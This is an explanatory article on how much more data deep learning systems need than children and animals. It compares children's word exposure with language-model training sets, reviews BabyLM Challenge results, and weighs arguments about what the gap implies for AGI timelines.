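# Sample inefficiency of deep learning compared with human and animal learning

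## What is sample efficiency, and what is argued from it?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training uses data to tune those numbers. Today's chatbots, image recognisers and game-playing programs all use deep learning. Such systems usually need far more data than a person or an animal needs to learn the same thing. Researchers call this a difference in sample efficiency, or data efficiency, which means how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Some writers infer from the gap that current methods lack something essential, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth and competence of a human mind, is therefore still far off.

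### Counting samples

Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, define sample efficiency as the amount of data a learning system requires to attain any chosen target level of performance. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, turned the idea into a formula:

Sample efficiency (task, score, algorithm) = 1 / (samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task)

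Comparing how many samples two learners need to reach the same score is easier to interpret than comparing their scores after the same amount of data. A learner that needs half as many samples is twice as sample-efficient, but one that scores twice as many points in a video game may not be playing twice as well.

No learner has a single sample efficiency. In an invented example, two networks learn to tell sparrows from finches in photographs.

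| | Photographs needed for 80% correct | Photographs needed for 95% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, starting from random parameters | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Network B, with earlier training on a million other photographs | 20 | 2,000 |

B is fifty times as efficient as A at the lower level and ten times as efficient at the higher one. With chest X-rays instead of birds, B might be only slightly more efficient than A, because X-rays look little like anything in its earlier photographs. If the million earlier photographs are included in B's count, B is less efficient than A at both levels.

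Real measurements show the same pattern. *Baby Scale* (2026) examined small language models trained on the speech that individual children hear, and found that more data kept improving their grammar but helped much less with word meaning and knowledge of the world. The level of performance chosen for the comparison matters as much as the task. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tested models on the grammatical rules for which noun a pronoun can refer to. With about 10 million words of training, models beat chance, as four-year-olds do. With 100 million words they plateaued near 75 per cent, while children reach 90 per cent by the age of six. The data needed by models and children can therefore be compared for above-chance performance, but no ratio can be computed for 90 per cent accuracy because the models did not reach it.

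Theory also predicts that the final reductions in error will take the most samples. For the simplest formal model of learning by trial, *Statistical limits and conditional complexity in real-world reinforcement learning* gives a lower bound on the samples that any algorithm needs in the worst case. The bound grows with the number of situations multiplied by the number of possible actions. It also grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε quadruples the bound.

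Sample efficiency depends on earlier knowledge. The psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, and in each pair the same object always hid food. He replaced each pair after six rounds. After many pairs, as Botvinick and colleagues recount, the monkeys needed to look under only one object in a new pair to know which to choose. They needed one trial if only the new pair is counted, but hundreds if the earlier pairs are included. In general, strong initial assumptions reduce the data a learner needs, provided the assumptions are right. The same effect appears in machines. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) reports that one search system matched the accuracy of another with roughly 70 times fewer training examples, because the part being trained had only a narrow skill left to learn.

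Counting trials is a crude way to compare learning a maze with learning a grammar, because one experience can carry much more information than another. Meister (2022), in *Learning fast and slow*, therefore plots the information an animal extracts against the number of experiences it took. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that "sample efficiency" may be a rough label for a mix of different abilities. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust any single ratio comparing the sample efficiency of humans and machines.

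### Where a language model gets its data

A modern language model learns in several ways, and each has its own count of samples.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, where a token averages about three quarters of an English word. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The adjustments have to be small, or new learning would overwrite old learning, and this is one reason the network learns slowly.

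Post-training is any further adjustment of the parameters after pretraining to give the model particular skills and behaviour. It uses far less text and may include worked examples from human experts.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial, with a reward signal for good outcomes. The reward may be the score in a video game, or it may come from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem. The samples are attempts or moves, and a system may make a very large number of them. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training, though game-playing systems have often used it to learn from scratch, starting from random parameters.

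In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. A model pretrained on trillions of tokens can learn a small new convention this way from one example, so the amount of data it needs depends on whether pretraining is counted.

### Compute, time and energy

Sample efficiency is different from compute efficiency, which concerns the amount of calculation a learner needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. Such figures do not by themselves measure how much less text the models need, though people sometimes quote them as evidence that machines are learning from less data.

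Training time can even fall as the amount of data rises. In Dorner's figures for Atari video games, the 2015 system DQN trained on 200 million frames in nine and a half days, and the 2019 system MuZero trained on 20 billion frames in twelve hours. MuZero used a hundred times as much data in about a nineteenth of the time because it ran on faster chips working in parallel. Current work shows smaller differences between data use and training time. The training method proposed in *RL-IF* (2026) needed less data on average than a rival method in all six test environments, but less time in only five.

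Learners can also be compared by energy use. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) notes that training a large language model takes gigawatt-hours of energy, while a brain uses less than one kilowatt-hour a day. A brain therefore uses less than seven megawatt-hours by the age of eighteen, and one gigawatt-hour would power at least 150 brains from birth to that age. This ratio does not measure how many words either learner needed.

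### Efficiency as a definition of intelligence

Some researchers define intelligence as the efficiency of learning. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that engineers can bring a system to any level of skill at a given task with enough data or built-in knowledge, so a chess program's skill isn't evidence of a general ability to learn. A person's skill at chess is reasonable evidence of that ability, because nobody is born knowing the game and anyone who plays it well must have learned it.

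Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, taking account of what it started with, what it experienced and how far the tasks go beyond their training examples. Apart from weights for how much we value each task, a task contributes the expected value of

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The terms are defined exactly, using the length of computer programs. The reference point is the shortest program that performs the task well enough. *Priors* are the fraction of that program that the learner's initial state already supplies. *Experience* is the total relevant information that is new to the learner at each step, so repetition adds nothing once there is nothing left to learn from it. *Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction of the program still missing when the initial state is taken together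 with the shortest program that performed perfectly in training. If that training program is good enough for the test, the difficulty is zero, and however high the system scores, it earns no credit.

Dorner's formula counts only samples, whereas Chollet's also counts inherited knowledge against the learner. This matters for humans, who are born with assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space. Chollet's formula does not count innate learning strategies against the learner, because he treats them as part of the intelligence being tested. Since nobody can fully measure a person's prior knowledge, he recommends comparing only learners with similar priors, on tasks that both can learn, at a fixed level of skill that both can reach. His puzzle test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is an attempt to meet those conditions.

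Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition, and he does not claim that it is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built on one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. A system that scores badly by Chollet's formula can still be highly skilled, and its effects on the world depend on its skill, so the definition cannot show that an inefficient learner is harmless.

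### The argument in six premises

The case against an early arrival of dangerous general AI has the following parts, each of which raises its own question.

1. People learn from far less data than deep learning systems do. *How large is the gap in language, in games, in driving?*
2. The comparison is fair. *Should the human count include what the senses deliver, what evolution built in and what the person learned earlier in life?*
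3. The gap is not closing. *How much do larger models and better training methods reduce the need for data?*
4. Current systems therefore lack an essential ingredient. *What could it be, and do existing methods already contain a version of it?*
5. Finding the ingredient will take a long time. *How predictable is the research, and could AI systems speed it up?*
6. A dangerous general agent needs the ingredient. *Could a system do great harm while still learning inefficiently?*

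If all six hold, such an agent is not close. People often state the case more briefly. For example, *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page by an academic critic of AI hype, argues that current systems do not learn as a general intelligence would, noting that the author's four-month-old will never need to download Wikipedia before learning to speak.

Few people dispute that there is a gap. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) puts it at many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for language. The inference that deep learning lacks some ingredient is much less secure. If the comparison is unfair, part of the difference comes from what each learner started with, and the learning method may not be the cause. Even a fair and stable gap might have a mundane cause, such as the small size of present networks or developers having so much text that they had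 little reason to use it sparingly. Whether the gap is closing also depends on the level of performance required. Dorner found that, in results up to 2020, sample efficiency on Atari games doubled every 11 months when systems had to match DQN, but every 18 months when they had to match a stronger successor.

### Two recent versions

The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that AI has improved mainly because developers supplied more and better data, along with the compute to produce it. He sees no clear progress in training efficiency over the last few years, and he estimates that humans are close to a million times more sample-efficient at language. He describes even reinforcement learning as a way to manufacture data. The developer uses compute to generate many attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model trains on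 those. This works only if the model already has some chance of finding a correct solution, so developers need human experts, hundreds for each skill by his estimate, to write sample answers and marking schemes for tasks as narrow as polishing a Word document.

He cites how quickly rivals catch up as evidence. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and a competitor can extract data from a public service much more easily than a training trick. This evidence is only suggestive, because ideas also spread quickly through published papers and staff who change employers, which would produce a short lag too.

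Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, and that a large collection of slowly learned skills does not amount to it. Bouchard therefore puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than one in a thousand. The post also argues that developers can't make up for inefficiency with more computing power and data, because electricity and data centres limit scaling and many skills have no large dataset. Nearly all psychotherapy sessions, for example, go unrecorded for privacy reasons. Having a skill also normally includes adapting when conditions change. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, reached the top league and then levelled off. Some leading players suspect that its few opponents there played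 it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it, while AlphaStar had stopped learning and could not adapt to them.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, another of Bouchard's posts, lists data efficiency as one of six open problems that must all be solved before AGI arrives. Bouchard considers AGI very unlikely within five to ten years, but doesn't choose between 30 years and 120 after that, because nobody can predict basic science. Having to solve six problems lowers the odds of an early arrival. But if discovery is that unpredictable, odds of more than a thousand to one against AGI in the next seven years look overconfident. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also believes that something fundamental is missing, but he thinks discovering it could make general AI cheap to train.

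Forethought, a research organisation, agrees that today's AI systems need a lot of data but rejects the reassuring conclusion that a remedy must be slow to find. It expects AI systems to become good enough at AI research to invent a sample-efficient learning algorithm. Such an algorithm might be developed on virtual tasks and then fail in the real world, but Forethought replies that learning algorithms generalise well even though trained networks generalise badly. For example, a network that has mastered chess is poor at Go, but the procedure that trained it can also train a network to master Go. Forethought and Bouchard disagree about whether a system that needs so much data can do original research. Bouchard thinks it can't, because research changes too constantly for a slow learner. Forethought concedes that a shortage of data could plausibly delay the automation of AI research, since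 there are few records of skills such as judging which experiment to run.

Others can reject the last premise, that a dangerous agent needs to learn efficiently. Patel makes a similar point about economic value. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so a system that learned extremely inefficiently can still be very profitable to run, at least for tasks common enough to train for in advance. The same reasoning would apply to harmful work, to the extent that it resembles tasks with plenty of training data.

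## How many words does a child hear, and how many does a language model read?

People most often cite the gap in language, where they can compare the number of words a person has heard and read by a given age with the amount of text used to train a model. Published ratios of training text to human exposure range from about a thousand to nearly a million, mostly because writers choose different people and different models.

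### Recording a child's day

Older estimates came from short visits. In the best-known American project, Betty Hart and Todd Risley's team recorded 42 families for one hour a month and scaled the hour up to a whole day. The visits were usually in the early evening, when families talk a lot, so the totals were probably too high.

Researchers now use a small recorder that a child wears all day in a clothing pocket. The most common system, LENA, has software that sorts the sound into adult speech, the child's own voice, other children, overlapping voices, television, noise and silence. It then detects consonants and vowels in the clear adult speech and uses a statistical formula to estimate the number of words, without recognising any of them. In 70 hours of recordings that people also transcribed, the software counted 2 per cent fewer words than the transcribers. Independent checks have found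 that it overestimates some of the other things it measures.

In the Denver area, 329 English-speaking families made more than 3,000 usable twelve-hour recordings of children aged two months to four years. The children heard about 12,300 adult words a day. Because this figure hardly changed with age after the first five months, multiplying it gives a reasonable estimate of about 4.5 million words a year and 22 million by a child's fifth birthday.

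The number of words a child hears varies widely between families. In Denver, the most talkative 2 per cent of families and the quietest 2 per cent differed by about 20,500 words a day, or 30 million words over four years. In another set of homes, with children aged two to four, daily counts ranged from about 3,200 to 45,500 words. Averages also vary between studies. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* found averages from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour in earlier research.

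Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, describe a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. To set the amount, they took a range of 2 to 7 million words a year from all-day recordings, which gives 24 to 84 million words by the age of twelve, and rounded up to 100 million. That is generous, since a child who heard the Denver average would reach only about 54 million by that age.

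### Whose speech counts?

The Denver figure covers all adult speech within about three metres of the child, including speech to other people. It leaves out other children's speech, which matters much more in some places than in Denver.

Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019), in *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, studied the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in lowland Bolivia. Observers in six villages noted every half hour what each person present was doing. Somebody was talking to the baby in only 18 of the 1,546 observations of babies under one, or 0.7 minutes an hour. Children under four received less than a minute of one-to-one speech per daylight hour, compared with about four minutes for other people in the same places. The observers were recording every kind of activity, so families had little reason to talk more than usual. But the method measures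 minutes, not words, and it leaves out speech addressed to a group that includes the child.

If people talk at 150 words a minute and the day has twelve hours of daylight, one minute of speech an hour comes to roughly 1,800 words a day, about a seventh of the Denver figure. Tsimane children overhear around ten minutes of conversation an hour, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers study the universality of language acquisition* (2017). At the same speed, that is 18,000 words a day, more than the Denver children heard. So a Tsimane child hears either far less than an American child or somewhat more, depending on whether overheard speech counts. The total also depends on which sounds are counted. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, found that it quadrupled in Tsimane recordings when they added background,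 overlapping and non-linguistic sounds to near, clear speech.

Other small-scale societies show the same contrast. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports that Shipibo-Konibo children in Peru hear 3.9 minutes of speech addressed to them per hour and 16.3 minutes of surrounding speech. For children learning Yélî Dnye in Papua New Guinea, the figures are 3.1 and 35.9 minutes. Cristia and colleagues also cite a comparison between Chicago and a Mayan community in Mexico. At 13 or 14 months, the Chicago children heard eleven times as many utterances addressed to them as the Mayan children did, but only about three and a half times as many in total. Other children produced 60 per cent of the sentences around the Mayan infants and 8 per cent of those around the American ones. A recorder that counts only adult words would therefore miss most of what the Mayan infants heard.

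It isn't clear how much children learn from speech meant for others. Several studies that Cristia and colleagues review found that speech addressed to children helps their vocabulary more than overheard speech does. But *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* describes tests with Tseltal Maya babies in Mexico, whose mothers carry them on their backs for most of the day. The researchers tracked where the babies looked to see whether they recognised common nouns, and found that they knew many words. For a comparison with language models, it seems fairer to count everything within earshot, because almost all of a model's training text was also written for somebody else. Counting only speech addressed to the child would widen the gap.

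### From a day to twenty years

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, used such measurements to set rough limits on how many words children have heard at different ages. His upper limit for speech is a million words a month, and his lower limit, for children who grow up with little language around them, is 100,000. By the age of five, a child would therefore have heard between 6 million and 60 million words. The Denver average, about 370,000 words a month, is between the two monthly limits.

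The lower limit by age twenty is about 30 million words, assuming no reading. For the upper limit, Frank assumes a person who reads two or three books a week, each about 100,000 words long. That is roughly 13 million words a year, or about 195 million over fifteen years. Twenty years of speech at the higher rate adds 240 million, and Frank rounds the total to 400 million. He allows that constant readers could go higher. He also calls the speech limit soft, and the most talkative home mentioned above would exceed that limit.

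Other estimates are similar. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses 350 million words for an average person of college age, while *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million by the age of thirteen, with a plausible range of 50 to 200 million. Estimates for any one age vary by a factor of roughly four to ten, but the totals for a five-year-old in a quiet home and a twenty-year-old who reads a lot differ by a factor of nearly seventy.

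### The text in a training set

Some companies publish the size of their training sets, but many keep it secret, so the figures here may not include the largest. Frank gives 500 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and about a trillion for DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022. Meta reported about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3 in 2025. Even BERT, a small Google model from 2018, had a training set of more than 3 billion words, which is well over what a person encounters in a lifetime, according to Warstadt and colleagues.

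Tokens must be converted into words before a model's training data can be compared with what a child hears. At three quarters of a word per token, Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words. The rate depends on the text and on how the software splits it. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, 24 million words of conversation with children became about 47 million tokens, or nearly two per word. Computer code has many tokens that don't correspond to any word. But for ordinary English, the choice of rate changes the final ratio by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

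A developer with little text can train a model on it many times. A model that goes through 100 million words twenty times has processed 2 billion, but the BabyLM rules count only the 100 million. One reason the organisers give is that people also revisit some of their experiences in memory. Under that rule, the ratio compares how much distinct language each learner met and is a poor measure of how much practice each had.

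### Working out the ratio

Three pairings of a person and a model cover most of the published range.

| Person | Words heard or read | Model | Words in training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy reader aged 20 (Frank's upper limit) | 400 million | GPT-3 | 375 billion | about 940 |
| Child aged 13 (the BabyLM allowance) | 100 million | Llama 3.1 | 11.25 trillion | about 110,000 |
| Person aged 20 who hears little and does not read (Frank's lower limit) | 30 million | Qwen 3 | 27 trillion | about 900,000 |

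Between the first row and the last, the model's text grows 72-fold and the person's total shrinks about 13-fold. Together these choices widen the gap from a thousandfold to nearly a millionfold. The gap can be even larger, as Qwen 3 had about 4.5 million times as many words as a five-year-old at Frank's lower limit, but only about 68,000 times as many as his heavy reader.

Published estimates of the gap differ for the same reasons. Frank puts it at three to five orders of magnitude because he compares models from 2020 to 2022 with everyone from small children in quiet homes to literate adults. Warstadt and colleagues give three or four orders of magnitude for a thirteen-year-old. *Reading Without a Reader* studied the small Pythia models, which were trained on 300 billion tokens, and its figures imply a ratio of about 2,300. Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that people are close to a million times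 more efficient is near the ratio in the last row of the table, which compares a recent training set with a low human word count.

The gap in text has widened since 2020 because developers have multiplied their training sets while people hear as many words as before. Qwen 3 can do far more than GPT-3 could, so the two ratios are for different levels of performance, and the wider gap doesn't mean that models have become worse learners.

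### The data supplied and the data needed

A recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can write in dozens of human languages and many programming languages, and answer questions about law, medicine and chemistry. A five-year-old speaks one or two languages and knows none of those subjects. An adult may know one of them well. Much of a model's training text covers things that the person in the comparison never learns.

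This breadth could account for a large part of the ratio. If, for illustration, only 1 per cent of Qwen 3's text were everyday English of the kind that teaches grammar and common words, counting only that text would shrink the ratio a hundredfold. It would still leave 270 billion words, 9,000 times as many as the twenty-year-old in the last row had heard.

But the 270 billion would also overstate how much text a model needs. Developers keep adding text as long as it improves some part of the model, even after the model has mastered English grammar. The size of a training set is therefore only an upper limit on the data the model needed for any one skill. To find how much a skill requires, researchers have to train models on different amounts of text, or test one model repeatedly during training, and see how much text it takes to reach the chosen level of skill.

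*Reading Without a Reader* tested Pythia models on grammar, using a test in which guessing scores about 50 per cent. A model with 160 million parameters started at 48 per cent and reached 74 per cent after 300 billion tokens. A model with 410 million parameters reached about 80 per cent on the same amount of text, so a score of 74 per cent doesn't always require 300 billion tokens. In the BabyLM tests, which include grammar, some models trained on 100 million words have beaten models trained on trillions. For the grammar of one language, ratios of a model's words to a child's in the hundreds of thousands are almost certainly far too large.

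Grammar may be easier for models to learn than flexible reasoning, however. Frank points out that a child who has heard very little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. By his account, models trained on human-sized amounts of text could at best produce incoherent continuations and could not pick up a task from the prompt at all. The ability to reason about new tasks seemed to appear only with very large training sets. If so, the data gap between children and models is much wider for flexible reasoning than for grammar, at least when models receive only text and the count leaves out what a child sees and does.

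Frank also suggests that some of the apparent difference comes from unequal tests, since researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard reasoning problems. He still expects a gap under equal conditions, because in 2023 adults could pass most of the tests that researchers set for models, after hearing and reading only a tiny fraction of the text that models train on. Today's models cover more specialist subjects than any one adult, which weakens that comparison but doesn't remove the problem. A fair ratio would use the amount of text a model needs to match one adult's abilities, which we can't infer from the size of a frontier training set.

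## What can a model learn from a child's share of words?

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from roughly as many words as a child hears. Entrants train small models from scratch on at most 100 million words or, in a smaller track, at most 10 million. The average child in the Denver recordings would hear 10 million words in a little over two years.

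### The corpus and the rules

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 100-million-word corpus that the organisers supply. About 29 million words come from transcripts of conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified English Wikipedia and 9 million from other conversations. Entrants may use different text if they keep to the word limit.

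Since 2025 the organisers have also limited repetition. A model may process 100 million words in total on the smaller track and a billion on the larger one, which allows ten passes through a full-sized training set. More passes had raised scores in 2024, which favoured teams with more computing power, and the organisers thought dozens or hundreds of repetitions bore little resemblance to childhood. The limit remains in the 2026 rules on the BabyLM website, but it is still lenient. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that a child meets each piece of language once, whereas a model can go over the same 100 million words ten times.

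### Choosing between two sentences

The main grammar test is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50 per cent. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs generated from templates, 1,000 for each of 67 types of contrast.

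The two human baselines come from twenty paid judges, who each answered 335 pairs, five of each type. A single judge chose the intended sentence roughly 90 per cent of the time, while the judges' combined answers were right 96 per cent of the time. Combining answers removes individual slips. If three people are each right 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 97 per cent of the time. The lower baseline reflects one person's performance on a dull task, and the higher one is closer to the grammar that speakers share. Since a model doesn't make mistakes through inattention, the higher figure seems the better target, though Bazin and colleagues count anything near 90 per cent as high performance.

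They collected these scores from several years of research:

| Model or person | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | 10 million words | 73% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million words | 75% |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| One person | | about 90% |
| Several people's combined answers | | 96% |

With 100 million words, the best model comes within a few points of a single person but remains ten points below people's combined answers. Ten times as much text added only five points to GPT-BERT's score. Training method mattered at least as much, since ELC-BERT, the 2023 winner, scored higher with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. On this test, then, a good part of the apparent need for data comes from particular methods rather than from neural networks in general.

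GPT-BERT won in 2024, before the limit on repetition, and only a third of its training text came from the BabyLM corpus. Another third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a much larger language model. The word limit covers that text but not the text the larger model was trained on. The organisers later trained their own versions of GPT-BERT for ten passes on the standard corpus. One of these scored 72 per cent at 10 million words, according to the leaderboard figures in *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026). That version was trained mostly to predict the next word, so the nine-point difference could come from the objective, the text or the number of passes.

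### Have the scores kept rising?

In 2025, no entry beat GPT-BERT at 100 million words. The winning entry averaged 58.4 across the language tests, while the strongest GPT-BERT baseline averaged 63.0. An early abstract of the organisers' paper reported an improvement, but the final text does not. At 10 million words, the winner beat the baselines by 58.3 to 57.3.

The organisers will hold the 2026 workshop on 28 October, according to ACL's *The 2nd BabyLM Workshop* (2026), so the scores published so far come from the leaderboard and individual entries. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the highest English BLiMP score at 100 million words was 80.75 per cent on 6 May, more than two months before the last submission date. On the smaller track, Looped GPT-BERT scored 71 per cent with 12 million parameters, almost matching a GPT-BERT baseline with 31 million, which reduces the memory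 needed but not the data.

Knowledge of the world has proved harder than grammar to learn from so little text. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that beat the GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine tests. On a test of everyday knowledge, it had the highest score on the leaderboard for models trained on 100 million words, but that score was 59.5 per cent, and guessing gives 50.

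The 2026 challenge also has a new track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe an entry that ranked first when they submitted it and scored 11 points above their baseline. Part of the gain came from training on text that a large language model had summarised and translated. This is useful for languages with little text, but as with Cosmopedia, the word count leaves out the data used to train the model that rewrote the text.

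### What helped and what did not

Changes to the training objective, the task a model is trained on, have been among the most reliable sources of improvement. GPT-type models predict each token from the ones before it, BERT-type models fill in blanks using the words on both sides, and GPT-BERT does both. The 2025 winner at 10 million words, also by Edman and Fraser, more often blanked out the words that were hardest for the model to predict. The winner at 100 million words was a diffusion model, a relative of the BERT type that learns to restore text with varying amounts missing.

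Bazin and colleagues also found that fill-in-the-blank models outscored next-word models. One likely reason is that the blanks move between passes through the text, so the same sentence gives the model a different exercise each time. The method is less attractive as an account of how children learn, because children learn to produce sentences and a pure fill-in-the-blank model is poorly suited to that.

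Changes to the architecture, the way a network's parts connect, also helped, as did simpler choices such as how to split words. One team in 2025 split them into meaningful parts, such as "un-" and "-ness", instead of the usual statistical fragments, and reported gains of about 20 per cent on world knowledge and 40 per cent on keeping track of objects in a story. The amount of compute used was not strongly related to scores in either of the main tracks.

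Many entrants have arranged the training text from easy to hard, to imitate the way children hear simple speech first. They have ranked it by sentence length, vocabulary variety and grammatical complexity. This was again the most popular approach in 2025, but it has brought no consistent benefit. Entrants had more success when they used measurements from the model itself, for instance by concentrating on passages it predicted badly.

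Training on images has also produced disappointing results. No entry beat the organisers' image-and-text baselines in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 averaged 19.9 on the text tests, against 31.1 for the better baseline. A separate team found that training on images lowered a model's grammar scores. The set-up may explain these results, because the organisers supplied images already processed by another network, and entrants could not easily train the visual part themselves. The results are therefore weak evidence about how sight affects a child's language learning. Studies using head-mounted cameras worn by children test this more directly.

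### Learning from a teacher

In 2025 the organisers added a track in which a larger model could teach the model being trained, called the student. The student could take in at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and write at most 100 million of its own. The teacher could correct or grade the student's writing, but the student could not use the teacher's parameters or the probabilities the teacher assigned to each word.

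The organisers' own system worked in 20 rounds. The student model completed unfinished passages, and a teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, rewrote each completion to make it grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student then trained on the corrected passages and learned to prefer the teacher's versions to its own. In the winning entry, the student finished stories, the teacher graded them for readability, coherence and creativity, and the student learned from the grades by reinforcement learning. With less than a million tokens of this practice, it improved at telling connected stories and tracking the things in them about as much as a model trained on 100 million tokens.

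The gains were limited. The winner averaged 54.4 on the language tests and the organisers' system 54.1, both below the GPT-BERT baselines that learned from text alone. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining. *URCHIN* (2026) reports a BLiMP score of 63 per cent for that year's teacher-based baseline at 10 million words, compared with 65 for plain GPT-2. Feedback seems to help with the skill that the teacher grades. These results are weak evidence about the social side of human learning, because a conversation with a parent gives a child much more than a grade for a story.

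### Can anyone learn grammar from examples alone?

BabyLM scores also bear on an old dispute in linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that the language children hear is consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same complex rules. He concluded from this poverty-of-the-stimulus argument that they must be born with constraints specific to language, which he called Universal Grammar.

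The usual example is how children learn to form questions. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" might infer a rule that moves the first "is" to the front, or one that moves the main clause's "is". Both rules work for short sentences. For "The dog that is barking is hungry", the first rule gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" and the second gives the correct question. Sentences that distinguish the rules are rare in speech to children, but children settle on the second.

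Language models have no built-in constraints specific to language, so they offer a partial test of whether learners need such constraints. If a model learned the right rule from as many words as a child hears, a general learning method would be enough. A model's failure would be weaker evidence, because a different general method might succeed.

So far the models mostly fail on the disputed rules. PoSH-Bench, the source of the earlier pronoun results, has 4,500 minimal pairs covering constructions from the debate. GPT-2 scored 65 per cent on it after training on 10 million words. It barely beat chance on forming questions, and did no better with 50 million words. In another experiment that Bazin and colleagues review, networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children did not learn the main-clause rule either. Networks trained on the same text were also close to chance on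 sentences such as "Which article did you file without reading?", in which one question word fills two gaps.

Realistic input did not help much either, though the evidence is mixed. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. The winning 10-million-word entry of 2025 used no child-directed speech. However, one study found that text chosen to resemble a child's experience worked better than Wikipedia.

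Bazin and colleagues infer that these models and children learn differently, because an accurate model of a child should respond to the conditions in which children learn. They acknowledge that Tsimane children hear little speech addressed to them, but argue that all of a young child's input is speech of some kind, so the proportion of speech in the training text should still matter. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since nobody knows how well a child would learn grammar from encyclopedia articles read aloud.

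Their main conclusion is that small language models do not refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, contrary to what some linguists and philosophers have claimed. They add that the models' failures do not show that Universal Grammar is necessary.

Wilcox (2025) and other organisers of the challenge are more encouraged, arguing in *Bigger is not always better* that the first BabyLM results showed that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a human-like way. The two groups largely agree about the scores but use them to answer different questions. To refute Chomsky, a model would have to master the disputed rules, and by that standard Bazin and colleagues are right. Broad competence matters more for judging the size of the data gap, and a score of 86 per cent on 67 types of contrast shows that a network can learn much of English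 grammar without trillions of words.

Bazin and colleagues also argue that consistently high scores still require far more text than a human encounters. That is doubtful for BLiMP, because Charpentier and colleagues report that some small entries are comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. If so, training on much more text has done little to close the remaining gap between models and people on this test. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since a sentence's probability depends on its meaning and word choice as well as its grammar.

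### Learning a task from the prompt

Models trained on a child's share of words fall short most clearly at learning a new task from the prompt. The 2025 organisers had hoped to test comprehension by putting each task in the prompt, which would have saved computing time. They found that training on so little data did not produce robust in-context learning, so they went back to adjusting the parameters for every task, using up to 10,000 labelled examples.

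Induction heads are small mechanisms that form inside a network during training. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a passage has already mentioned "Mrs Okafor", for instance, the head makes "Okafor" more probable after the next "Mrs". In-context learning depends on mechanisms of this kind, and research found that induction heads develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

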